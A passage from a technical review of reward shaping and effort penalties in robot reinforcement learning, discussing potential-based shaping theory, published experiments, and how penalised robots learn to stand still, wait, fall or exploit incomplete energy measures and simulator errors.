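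In mechanics, the choice of zero height never affects the motion, so a reward contains a mistake if that choice changes the best policy. This is easy to test. Setting the final potential to zero fixes the problem, because the last step then cancels everything the potential term added in earlier steps.

The zero height can still affect how fast the robot learns. Müller and Kudenko showed that adding a constant to the potential everywhere except at terminal states shifts the reward for every non-terminal step by a fixed amount. In sparse-reward tasks, they used such shifts to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Measuring the humanoid's energy from a level 194 J lower would add 1.94 to each of these rewards, before weighting. Müller and Kudenko also warn that the step into a terminal state has to undo the shift. The resulting jump in reward can draw early exploration towards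 any terminal state, or drive it away from all of them, including the good ones.

### Potentials that depend on actions, time or advice

Torque is an action, so a potential that depends on actions would be useful for effort. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to such potentials in 2003. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the learned value of each action is too low by Φ(s, a). The robot must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions, or it will choose the wrong ones.

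Devlin and Kudenko (2012) studied potentials that change during training, such as an energy potential whose weight the designer gradually raises. The best policies stay the same if each step uses the potential in force when the robot left s and the one in force when it arrived at s′. This is easy to get wrong because many learning algorithms store old steps and reuse them. Bahrpeyma points out that recalculating both halves of a stored shaping reward with the current potential gives a static shaping term that is valid for the moment. Recalculating only the arrival half breaks the cancellation.

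In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed the most ambitious extension, a way to turn any reward into a potential. A second learner would run alongside the first and estimate the long-run total of that reward, with its sign reversed, for use as an action-dependent potential Φₜ. They argued that if the estimate started at zero, nothing would need to be added back at the end. If this had worked, a designer could have supplied a squared-torque penalty and obtained a hint that left the optimal behaviour unchanged.

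The method doesn't work. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identifies the error in the proof. The proof adds back the starting value Φ₀, which is correct only for the first step. After that, the amount to add back is the current potential Φₜ. The second learner's final estimates also show the problem. On average, they satisfy Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′), so the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. The first learner is then training on the original reward plus the raw penalty, which the method was supposed to avoid.

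Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest path, and more exploration didn't help. With the correct amount added back, the learner did find the shortest path. But when the adviser was helpful, the corrected version learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the choice of action towards the advice early in training, then reduces that bias to zero. The finished policy therefore doesn't depend on the advice, and bad advice only slows learning.

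Another family of methods gives the added reward during the episode and takes it back later. For an effort penalty, that would mean subtracting a penalty for torque as the robot moves and adding the total back at the end. The amount added back has to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a penalty on the first step of a 1,000-step episode needs a correction about 23,000 times as large at the end. Numbers that large are hard for any learner to handle, which may partly explain a result in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). In that paper, Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested methods of this kind, along with the fading tilt of Behboudian and colleagues, on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards. None did better than leaving the added reward, in this case a bonus for exploring, uncorrected.

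Forbes and colleagues' own method has a looser requirement: the total added reward may depend on what the robot does, provided that all the best actions stay equally good and every other action stays worse. The learner estimates the task return and the added return separately, and adjusts the added reward only when it would lead to the wrong choice. They report better results than with uncorrected bonuses on the same game. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates and assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

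Any method that preserves the full set of best policies must keep all the best actions equally good, so it can't break a tie in favour of the action that uses less energy. It can make an effort penalty safe only by removing the penalty's influence on the final choice.

### Case study: Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, combine a neutral energy term with one that isn't neutral, and they are clear about which is which. Their reward is

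R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λaᵀQa.

The potential Φ combines a measure of task progress, such as distance travelled, with −E. The reward's last term penalises large actions, much like a squared-torque penalty. For any fixed λ, changing Φ doesn't affect the best policy, but changing λ does. Liao and colleagues say that setting λ above zero is a deliberate trade of some task performance for lower energy use.

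Liao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated benchmarks with four learning algorithms, using five seeds each. The best results came with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that keeps its actions partly random to encourage exploration. The average return rose from 3,157 to 4,183 on Ant, a four-legged walker, and from 2,520 to 3,354 on Hopper, a single hopping leg. The gain on a humanoid was about 5%. The return on Ant fell from 610 to 456 with DDPG, an older algorithm. Liao and colleagues suggest that the energy potential drew the learner towards crouching with its joints still, as one would expect from a potential that is highest on the floor. They chose the new method's weights separately for each benchmark by grid search but ran the original algorithms on default settings, so some of the gains may come from tuning.

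They also trained with SAC, removing one part of the reward at a time, including the energy potential. The table gives the percentage by which each version fell short of the full method.

| Other added terms | Ant, without energy potential | Ant, with | Hopper, without | Hopper, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task potential and action penalty | 9.3 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Task potential only | 8.6 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
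| Action penalty only | 15.8 | 22.2 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

The energy potential helped only when both of the other terms were present. In the other two rows, adding it made the result worse on both robots. The Hopper differences may be noise, since the full method's return there had a standard deviation of about 11% across seeds. On Ant it was about 4%, so those differences are less likely to be noise. Liao and colleagues conclude that the energy potential stabilises learning, but the table shows only that it helped in combination with both other terms, with weights tuned for that combination.

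The action penalty gave a more consistent benefit. Adding it to the two potentials closed a gap of 17.2% on Ant and 20.7% on Hopper. If these scores measure the task reward, the learner without the penalty must have been well short of the best achievable score, because a penalty on actions can only lower that best score. The penalty improved the search, perhaps by discouraging rapid back-and-forth commands. Such commands leave the robot's energy almost unchanged, so the potential barely changes either.

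A weighted sum of two potentials is itself a single potential, so their full method already uses one. Their experiment with a merged potential therefore doesn't show that the task and energy potentials must stay separate. Merging them with the same total weight lowered the return by about 33% on Ant and 21% on Hopper, which they attribute to the two signals cancelling out. But the merged version changes how much weight each part gets, and it may also lack the action penalty, which the published settings list as zero although the text describes it as unchanged. Removing that penalty alone lowered the return on Hopper by 20.7%, nearly as much as merging the potentials did.

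The most worrying result is from LunarLander, a simulated landing task, where the return stayed near −400 throughout training with both potentials on and a very small action penalty (λ = 0.00001). Liao and colleagues attribute this to too little penalty on oscillating actions. But plain SAC, with neither the potentials nor the added penalty, scored 268, so it seems more likely that the potentials themselves were lowering the return and that a larger action penalty compensated. The published algorithm applies the same shaping formula on every step and gives no rule for the potential at the end of an episode. If the code doesn't set it to zero either, the potentials were not neutral.

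Results from their simulated van, which drove over slopes and slippery patches, raise a similar doubt. With the most detailed energy model, the van skidded least, with a maximum sideslip of 0.30° against 1.03° for plain SAC. But it also missed its target speed of 15 m/s by 2.5 m/s on average, compared with 0.23 m/s for a rougher energy model. A true potential can't cause that trade-off in the optimal policy, so either training stopped early or the term wasn't a true potential. The second explanation is quite possible, because the van's energy function includes the change in turning rate since the previous step, and the current state may not include the previous rate.

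Liao and colleagues also give a formula for how much an inaccurate energy model can reduce performance, and state that a 20% error reduces it by less than 5%. With their discount factor of 0.99 and energy weight of 0.01, the formula gives about 50%. But by the original theorem, the loss at the optimum is zero, because an accurate potential and an inaccurate one share the same best policy.

Finally, they claim better energy efficiency but do not report how much energy any of the policies used. Their results cover only returns, learning speed, variability and the van's stability.

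### Where could faster learning come from?

Liao and colleagues explain the faster learning with an extra term in the policy gradient. This gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters θ to raise the expected return. It multiplies ∇log π(a|s), the change that makes an action more likely, by the rewards that follow the action. According to their equation 11, shaping adds

α · 𝔼[Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · ΔΦₜ],

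where α is the energy weight and ΔΦₜ is the energy part of the shaping reward on step t. They argue that this term guides the learner even where the task reward is uninformative.

The telescoping sum shows that the expected gradient can't contain any such term. The shaped return is the old return minus Φ(s₀), and the starting state doesn't depend on θ, so the two returns have the same gradient. Equation 11 wrongly credits each action with only the shaping reward on its own step. An action also affects later shaping rewards, whose discounted total is −γΦ(sₜ₊₁). Adding that to the immediate γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) leaves −Φ(sₜ), which doesn't depend on the action. It therefore drops out of the gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy.

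The measured gains can still be real, because the cancellation holds on average and over complete returns, while real learners work with samples and with a second network's estimates of future reward. While those estimates are poor, the immediate shaping reward isn't fully cancelled, so it affects learning. The effect is temporary, and whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the potential was a good guess. This is probably the network version of Wiewiora's result about initial estimates. It would explain why a potential can speed up learning in one setting and slow it down in another, as the energy potential did in the ablations.

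The gains could also have less interesting causes. The action penalty alone reached 84% of the full method's score on Ant and 86% on Hopper, compared with about 75% for plain SAC on both. The task potential and the separate tuning may each explain much of the rest. Any potential left over at the end of an episode would also have changed the objective. Three fairly simple experiments could separate these explanations: setting the final potential to zero, tuning plain SAC as thoroughly as the full method, and starting a third learner's value estimates at Φ with no shaping.

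## Why do penalised robots stand still, wait or fall over?

An effort penalty can make the wrong behaviour score best or stop the learner from finding the right one. Either way, the robot often avoids the penalty by standing still, delaying its movement, or falling over to end the episode.

### Standing still

Suppose a robot should walk at 1 m/s, and that only its forward speed v matters. Its reward per step is

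exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25) − kv.

The first term rewards tracking the command, and the second is an effort penalty proportional to speed. Standing still earns 0.018 whatever the value of k.

From a standstill, a slight increase in speed raises the tracking term by about 0.15 per m/s. If k is smaller than that, moving slowly scores higher than standing still, and a learner that improves in small steps will gradually learn to walk. If k is larger, the first small increase in speed lowers the reward, so standing still is a local optimum even though a proper walk may score far more.

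| k | Best walking speed (m/s) | Reward at that speed | Speed needed to beat standing (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | any |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | −0.11 | none |

At k = 0.5, walking earns 28 times as much as standing, but the robot gains nothing until it reaches 0.37 m/s. If it stays still, the learning algorithm has failed to find the better behaviour, and a better algorithm could fix that. Above k ≈ 1.05, standing earns more than walking at any speed, so the reward is wrong for a designer who wants the robot to walk.

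The trap is probably harder for a real robot to escape, because an untrained policy starts with random twitches, which incur the penalties for torque and abrupt commands without moving the body forward.

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, has the same trap. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes a version in which the car earns 100 points at the goal and loses a² on every step before that, where a is the force applied, between −1 and 1. A learner that picks forces uniformly at random from that range loses a third of a point per step on average. Until it reaches the goal by luck, pushing less always improves its return.

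*MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020) reports the result for a version whose penalty is proportional to force. Applying no force gives a return of zero, and an ordinary neural network got stuck there unless it reached the goal in the first several episodes. In the few runs where it did, it learned quickly and scored over 90, so the failures came from the search rather than the reward. Making the actions more variable or adding a reward for randomness did not prevent them, possibly because independent random pushes mostly cancel out, while climbing the hill takes many pushes in a row in the same direction. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* encourages such sequences with a shaping reward for pushing in the direction the car is already moving.

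Discounting can make doing nothing the better policy, in which case the fault is in the reward, not the search. Consider a route that takes 100 steps at full force under the a² penalty. Without discounting, the penalty exactly cancels the 100-point reward. With γ = 0.99, the reward is worth only 37 points at the start while the penalty totals 63, so doing nothing is better. A gentler route might still score better than doing nothing. A designer has to compare policies by the discounted return that the learner maximises, or they may blame the search for a fault in the reward.

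### Reports from simulated and real robots

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a Unitree A1 quadruped to walk over rough ground. The robot received a reward of 20 times its forward speed, with the speed capped at 0.35 m/s. It was penalised for drifting and turning, and there were eight other penalties for things like work, impacts and sudden changes in torque. With all of them at full strength from the start, the robot "learns to stay in place", according to the main text. The supplement describes this failure as the robot learning to fall.

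The forward reward here rises steadily with speed from zero, so a robot can get stuck standing still even without the flat tail of an exponential reward. Training probably failed to find walking, even though walking would have earned more. In simulated tests, the trained robot earned about 5.2 per step for moving forwards, after the deduction for drifting and turning. Going by the published test results, the penalties for impacts and for changes in torque came to only about 0.2. Kumar and colleagues don't report the other six penalties, but those would have to be very large to make standing the better choice.

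Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same failure on a small open-source quadruped. Under their tracking reward, a robot that misses the command by 1 m/s still earns 37% of the maximum. They drew commands at random, up to 1.5 m/s forwards or backwards, 1 m/s sideways and 1 rad/s of turning, so a robot that never moves earns about 32% of the available tracking reward on average. Its share is even higher early in training, when they scaled the commands down.

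In the 2018 prosthetics challenge, the effort penalty was too small to explain why the simulated people stood still. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) collects the solutions from the contest, in which competitors had to make a simulated person with a prosthetic leg follow a commanded velocity. In the final round, each time step earned 10, minus the squared velocity error, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared muscle activations. With 19 muscles, the effort term could subtract at most 0.019. But standing still at the starting command of 1.25 m/s earned 8.4 out of 10, and a fall would end the episode and forfeit all later rewards. In the first round, the reward was 9 minus the squared error from 3 m/s, so standing still earned nothing.

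Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth, found that his agents settled into standing still. He multiplied the velocity penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so that standing earned −2 per step and walking at the right speed still earned 10. Aditya Bhatt, who came eighth, also thought the reward encouraged standing. He changed it to 10 divided by one plus the squared velocity error, which lowered the reward for standing to 3.9. Lance Rane, who came seventh, started each training episode at a random point in a recorded human stride. Without those varied starts, his agents learned to stay mostly still, which scored relatively well.

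The winning team scored 9,981 out of about 10,000, while standing would have earned roughly 8,400, so the agents that stood still had failed to find the behaviour that the contest rewarded most. But walking earned only a little more than standing, and a fall could lose a lot, which must have made walking harder to find.

In the following year's contest, which asked for walking with minimum effort, Akimov (2019), in *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation*, trained two learners on the same reward. The reward included a penalty on muscle commands and a bonus for body speed, and he had added the bonus because his early agents did not move. The first learner had an ordinary critic, the network that estimates future reward. For the first 30 hours it mostly stood with minimal effort, apart from small steps with one leg. The second had a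 critic that estimated each reward term separately and added up the results. It began learning to move from the start and reached about 160 points, compared with 140 for the first. The comparison appears to rest on a single run of each, but it is fairly direct evidence that the first learner stood still because it had not found a behaviour that scored better.

More recent robots have also stood still. Liang and colleagues' quadruped did so under a large energy weight, and the robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) did so probably because of the risk of falling.

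### Raising the penalty gradually

The usual remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the robot learns. Kumar et al. and Aractingi et al. both took the idea from a 2019 paper by Hwangbo et al. on the ANYmal quadruped.

Kumar and colleagues multiplied their eight penalties by a number k that started at 0.03. After each training iteration they raised it to the power 0.997, so

kₜ₊₁ = kₜ^0.997.

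Because k is below 1, this raises k towards 1. It reaches 0.46 after 500 iterations, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 2,000. Training lasted 15,000 iterations, so the robot trained under almost the full penalties for most of that time.

Aractingi and colleagues instead raised their penalty multiplier linearly and slowly from 0 to 1, so the robot first learned to follow commands in any way it could. They compared this with training without a curriculum, using three runs of each. The runs without a curriculum learned more slowly, varied more and ended with a lower reward. Those robots kept their penalties low but tracked the commanded speed poorly. A better policy existed under the same final reward, but training had failed to find it. Even with the penalties phased in, the robot also tracked poorly when it trained on rough ground from the start.

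The worked example shows why a schedule helps. At k = 0.1 there is no trap at zero speed, so the learner climbs to 0.99 m/s. As k rises to 0.5 and then 1.0, the best walking speed falls to 0.94 and then 0.87 m/s. The learner can follow it down in small steps, so it never has to cross the low speeds where moving is worse than standing.

The schedule can't fix a reward under which standing is best, because the final penalties are the same as they would have been without it. But it can hide the problem. At k = 1.2 standing is optimal, but walking at 0.83 m/s is still a local optimum, and a learner that arrived there from a smaller k will tend to stay. The robot then walks only because its search is stuck there, and more exploration or a restart from scratch could produce a robot that stands. Once k passes about 1.72, the walking optimum disappears. By then the best walking speed has fallen only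 to about 0.65 m/s, so a small further increase in the penalty takes the robot from walking slowly to standing still.

*Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, from 2026, reports a similar drop. Its robot, DoubleBee, balances on two wheels and uses tilting propellers to help it climb steps. The researchers trained it with no energy penalty for 1,900 iterations, until it could climb, then continued training from that one policy with five energy weights. With a weight of zero, the robot climbed at least one 6 cm step in 52.6% of simulated episodes. The figure was 39.8% with a weight of 4, about the same at 6, and 11.8% at 8.

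All five versions could climb at the start of training, so the low figure at weight 8 can't be explained by the robot never having learned how. In episodes where the robot climbed exactly one step, the penalty did reduce energy use, from 740 J at weight zero to 505 J at weight 8. But at the highest weight, the robot didn't climb at all in most episodes. The researchers trained each version only once, so the weight at which the robot stops climbing could change with another random seed.

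On Solo12, the decline was more gradual. When Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight on power loss from 0 to 10, average power at a command of 1.5 m/s fell from 17.7 to 7.7 W and the velocity error rose from 0.08 to 0.20 m/s. They write that training fails above 10, but their table includes a policy at 20 that still walked, using 5.5 W with an error of 0.28 m/s.

### Waiting, then running

If a task reward depends only on where the robot ends up, the robot can lower its discounted penalty by moving later. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) found this in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, when they trained an ANYmal quadruped to reach a point 1 to 5 m away. Each episode lasted six seconds. Penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt motion applied throughout, but the task reward applied only in the last second. That reward was 1/(1 + d²), where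 d is the distance to the target in metres.

The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to discounting. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for effort delayed by 100 steps is discounted to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its current value. The task reward arrives in the final second, so waiting doesn't reduce it as long as the robot reaches its goal in time.

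Running takes more effort per step than walking, but with discounting, waiting and then running can still incur a smaller total penalty. Suppose the robot has 250 steps to cover the distance and standing incurs no penalty. If it walks the whole way, its discounted penalty is 92 times the penalty for one walking step. If it waits for 100 steps and runs for the other 150, its discounted penalty is 28.5 times the penalty for one running step. Waiting therefore gives the smaller total unless the penalty for a running step is at least 3.2 times that for a walking step. At that break-even point, the run takes almost twice as much total effort as the walk.

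The run has to be 1.7 times as fast as the walk, and a legged robot could easily run at that speed while staying below the energy limit. In the Unitree G1 experiments, going four times as fast under the ordinary reward raised energy per metre by only 30%. In the pushed-mass example, waiting this long would not be worthwhile, because covering the same distance in three-fifths of the time takes 4.6 times the effort.

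A battery doesn't discount the future. Rudin and colleagues say that real energy consumption should be optimised without a discount factor, but their learning algorithm needs one to stay stable. They added a stalling penalty instead:

- −1 per step if the robot is moving at less than 0.1 m/s and is more than 0.5 m from the target
- 0 otherwise.

Before weighting, the penalty for waiting 100 steps at the start of an episode is then about 63 at γ = 0.99. A robot could avoid this penalty by creeping at just over 0.1 m/s and still leave most of the distance until the end. Whether this increases its total reward depends on how much effort creeping takes. Raising γ would address the cause more directly. At 0.998, the value Kumar and colleagues used, effort delayed by 100 steps still counts 82% as much as immediate effort, though the learner then has to estimate rewards further into the future.

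In simulation, the finished policies climbed stairs with 0.4 m steps at least 95% of the time, compared with 0.22 m steps for a policy trained to track a commanded velocity. They could cross gaps of 1.2 m, compared with 0.15 m. They also used less squared torque per metre at low speeds, with little difference at high speeds, and the trend was similar on the physical robot. However, Rudin and colleagues do not report a comparison with and without the stalling penalty, so these results don't show how much it contributed. They also found that training was less stable and that changing the random seed could make a run fail.

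Rudin and colleagues argue that scoring only the end of the episode stops the penalties from competing with the task, since a robot that arrives on time can take the gentlest way there. This holds for robots that arrive, but a robot that starts 1 m from the target earns half of the maximum task reward without moving, so a large enough penalty could still keep it there. The robot also needed an extra reward for moving towards the target to start exploring, which applied early in training, until the task reward reached half of its maximum.

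When the scoring period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. A physical robot would then have crashed, but the simulated episode ended before that could happen.

### Falling to stop the penalties

Training usually ends an episode when the robot falls. Kumar and colleagues ended an episode if the body dropped below 0.28 m or tilted too far. Ending the episode early saves computation, but it also means falling stops the penalties.

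Suppose every step nets −0.5 and γ = 0.99. Staying up indefinitely then has a return of

−0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50.

If a robot loses a net 0.5 reward on every step it stays up, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying up indefinitely gives a return of −50. Falling immediately, with a single penalty of 10 and no further losses, is better by 40. In an episode with a fixed end, falling immediately gives the higher return as long as at least 23 steps remain, which is under half a second at 50 steps a second. The fall penalty needed to make staying up the better choice grows with γ. At γ = 0.998, staying up indefinitely gives a return of −250, so the penalty would have to exceed 250.

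The supplement by Kumar and colleagues describes a robot that learned to fall, and their published reward may explain why. It includes neither a penalty for falling nor a bonus for staying up, and it penalises the size of the action, which they define as the target joint angles. Taken literally, this penalty applies even to a robot standing motionless on bent legs, so standing has a negative return and falling ends the losses.

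Scaling or shifting a reward can accidentally create an incentive to fall. In the prosthetics challenge, the third-placed team replaced the reward r with 0.1(r − 8), because rewards that were always positive slowed learning. A fall ended the episode, so subtracting a constant could change the best policy, which it can't do when every episode has the same length. After the change, a robot that missed its commanded velocity by more than 1.4 m/s received negative rewards, which it could end by falling.

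The sixth-placed team went further and gave −1 for any step whose original reward was 9.5 or less. An untrained policy would have scored best under this reward by falling at once. To avoid this, the team first trained for seven hours on an easier reward, which gave zero for standing and more the closer the robot's speed was to the command. With this two-stage reward, the share of test episodes that ended in a fall dropped from 36% to 21%.

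### Survival bonuses and clipped rewards

Designers often add a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step that the robot stays up. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) includes this bonus and the rules for ending episodes among the design choices that affect whether a simulated robot learns to walk. In the example above, a bonus of 0.6 raises the net reward per step from −0.5 to +0.1, so falling no longer increases the robot's total reward.

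If the survival bonus is too large, the robot can learn to stand still. Suppose survival earns 1 per time step and walking adds another 0.5 after penalties. With γ = 0.99, standing forever is worth 100. Walking is worth only about 75 if the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each time step, but about 136 if practice lowers that chance to 0.1%. The break-even point is about 0.5%, or one fall every four seconds at 50 time steps a second. A beginner that falls more often than this does better by standing, and then it never gets the practice that would make walking worthwhile. The prosthetics reward had much the same structure, because most of its 10 points per time step went to any agent that stayed on its feet.

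Another option is to clip each step's total reward at zero so that it is never negative. Falling then can't improve the return, however large the penalties are. Clipping also works somewhat like an automatic schedule, since penalties only matter once the robot earns enough task reward to offset them.

But clipping does not stop a robot from getting stuck standing still. In the worked example with k = 0.5, standing still earns 0.018, while the clipped reward is zero at every speed from about 0.06 to 0.33 m/s. The robot still earns less by moving slowly than by standing, and over much of that range it gets no signal that going faster would help.

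Clipping also removes any penalty beyond the point where a step's reward reaches zero, so a robot can reduce its effective penalty by concentrating its effort in a few steps. Suppose the task earns 1 per step and the robot incurs a total effort penalty of 10 over ten steps. If it spreads the penalty evenly, every step earns zero. If it puts all of the penalty into one violent step, that step is clipped to zero and the other nine earn 1 each. The robot then earns 9 instead of 0 for the same total penalty before clipping, so the clipped reward favours the kind of jerky movement that effort penalties are supposed to prevent.

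### Lingering near the goal

When each step has a positive reward and reaching the goal ends the episode, the robot may earn more by not finishing. The DoubleBee reward was designed with this problem in mind. The robot received rewards for its posture and for using its propellers, which came to about 9 per step even when it made no progress. An episode could last 600 steps, or 12 seconds. If the robot reached the goal at step 200, it received a goal reward of 1,000 but missed about 3,600 points, before discounting, from the remaining 400 steps.

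Discounting weakens the incentive to delay reaching the goal but may not remove it. Each step of delay adds 9 in reward but reduces the discounted value of the 1,000 goal reward by (1 − γ) × 1,000. At γ = 0.99 that loss is 10, so finishing is only slightly better. When γ is above about 0.991, delaying gives more reward than finishing.

The researchers therefore added 9 points to the goal reward for every step left in the episode, and also penalised stalling near the target. Arriving at step 200 now earned 1,000 + 9 × 400 = 4,600 points. The researchers describe the extra points as an approximate offset, because 9 was the average they observed and the calculation ignores discounting. If the robot later learned to earn more than 9 points per step while waiting, lingering could become worthwhile again.

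A large reward for finishing brings back the incentive to dive over the finish line. The DoubleBee robot received this reward only if it was close to the goal, at roughly the right height, nearly upright and not rotating fast. Rescoring the same simulated runs by horizontal distance alone raised the number of successes by as much as 6.3 times. In many of the extra successes, the robot had fallen over or was still rotating.

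## How can a robot lower the measured cost without saving energy?

A robot can lower its penalty and still do its task while draining the battery as fast as before. This can happen whenever the penalty counts only some of the energy that leaves the battery, because training then favours motions that use energy the penalty doesn't count.

### From the battery to the ground

Some of the battery's energy runs the robot's computer, sensors and motor electronics. The rest goes to the motors, where current produces torque and heats the windings. Friction in the gears and bearings turns more of the energy into heat. The remainder does mechanical work at the joints, which either adds to the body's mechanical energy or turns into heat through impacts and sliding feet. A braking joint takes energy from the body, and some of it may return to the battery if the electronics allow it.

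On the small Solo12 quadruped, Aractingi and colleagues penalised two of these losses, using constants that other researchers had identified for its actuators. The friction torque, in N·m, is

τ_f = 0.0477 sign(q̇) + 0.000135 q̇.

Friction wastes τ_f q̇ watts, and the windings waste (τ + τ_f)²/K. The constant K depends on the motor's resistance and its torque per amp, and a larger K means less heat at the same torque. For Solo12, K is 4.81 N·m·s. The penalty sums both losses over the 12 joints. It omits τq̇, the mechanical power each joint delivers, so it models the drivetrain's losses rather than all the power the battery supplies.

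A penalty on joint work can miss the energy lost in impacts, because gravity can supply that energy and the ground can absorb it without the motors doing any work. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, trained a Unitree A1 quadruped with such a penalty to cross stairs and gaps using a depth camera. A comparison version trained without the camera learned to go downstairs by falling onto each step and then steadying itself. It completed every descent, but the impacts detached its right hind leg at the hip. It probably fell mainly because it couldn't see the edges of the steps. But the work penalty didn't encourage it to step down gently, and a small separate penalty on sudden changes in foot force didn't prevent the falls.

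### Holding still and spinning fast

A joint with a larger motor than Solo12's might have K = 10 N·m·s. When it holds 20 N·m at zero speed, its mechanical power is 20 × 0 = 0, but its windings produce 20²/10 = 40 W of heat. Ignoring friction and electronics, it takes 2,400 J from the battery in a minute, enough to lift a 12 kg robot by 20 m.

If the same joint turns at 20 rad/s with a torque of 2 N·m, it delivers 40 W of mechanical power and its windings produce only 0.4 W of heat. The battery supplies almost the same power as before, but the squared-torque penalty is a hundred times smaller.

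| What the joint does | Battery power (W) | Signed power (W) | Absolute power (W) | Positive power (W) | Absolute torque | Squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 20 N·m at rest | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Turns at 20 rad/s with 2 N·m | 40.4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Drives at 4 rad/s with 20 N·m | 120 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| Brakes at 4 rad/s with 20 N·m | 0 or −40 | −80 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 400 |

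Each torque penalty is the same whether the joint is holding, driving or braking, although the battery power ranges from 120 W when driving to zero or less when braking. The braking joint takes in 80 W, of which 40 W heats the windings. The other 40 W recharges the battery if the electronics allow it, and otherwise becomes heat elsewhere.

Friction widens the gap between the squared-torque penalty and the power actually lost in fast, lightly loaded joints. With Solo12's constants, a joint applying 0.1 N·m while turning at 20 rad/s loses about 1 W, nearly all of it to friction. A joint holding 1 N·m at rest loses only 0.2 W, but its squared-torque penalty is 100 times larger.

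Each of the common penalties therefore leaves some expensive behaviour cheap.

| Penalty | What it follows | What it leaves cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | Winding heat, if the motors are alike | Fast motion at low torque |
| Absolute torque | Current in the motors | Fast motion; loading one joint instead of sharing the load |
| Signed work | Net mechanical energy delivered | Holding a load; braking, which earns a credit |
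| Absolute work | Energy delivered and absorbed | Holding a load |
| Positive work | Energy delivered | Holding a load; hard braking |
| Joint acceleration | Shaking and impact | Holding a load; fast motion at constant speed |
| Action rate | Sudden changes of command | Any effort under a constant command |

Some trained robots have lowered the measured cost without clearly saving energy. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* describes policies for the Unitree Go2 that minimised absolute torque before the researchers added a reward for natural-looking motion. Under one policy, the robot raised its body as high as it could, which lowered the torque at each step but left its joints little room to move, so it had to take short, rapid steps to keep up its speed. Under another, it moved two legs and dragged the other two. The researchers considered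 some of these gaits unsafe or infeasible on a real robot. The paper gives no battery readings for these gaits, so they may still have saved some energy.

### Energy from simulator errors

A simulator can create energy by mistake, whereas a real joint can absorb only energy that something supplied, such as a motor, gravity or a push. If simulated contacts add G joules during a steady stride while friction and impacts remove D joules, the motors' net work over that stride is D − G. When G exceeds D, the net work is negative, and a penalty on signed work becomes a reward.

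Simulators often let two bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart with a stiff spring. Suppose a foot moves 1 cm into the floor between two time steps, before the simulator applies any resistance. If the spring has a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, it adds ½ × 50,000 × 0.01² = 2.5 J of energy that had no source. Ten such contacts a second add 25 W.

Agarwal and colleagues penalised the absolute value of work to stop the policy from earning reward by exploiting inaccuracies in the contact simulation. They don't report what happened with signed work. Taken literally, their published formula adds up the work of all the joints before taking the absolute value, so one joint driving at 80 W and another braking at 80 W would cancel out and the penalty would be zero. Taking the absolute value at each joint before adding avoids this.

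A more recent reward function seems to have allowed negative penalties. Ayyıldız and Polat (2026), in *Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait*, trained a simulated humanoid with a power penalty that ranged from −1,000 to 4,000 before weighting. At its lowest, the penalty added 0.5 to the reward for a step, 20 times the fixed reward for staying upright. It was probably based on signed power, although the published results use absolute power. Ordinary braking can make signed power negative, so a negative penalty isn't evidence of a simulator error.

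Taking absolute values removes the credit, but the robot can still use energy the simulator creates by mistake. If a faulty contact throws the robot forward and ground friction uses up the energy, the joints do no work and all three work penalties stay at zero. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes several such cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers that twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats velocity and force as constant during each time step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors built up during fast motion.

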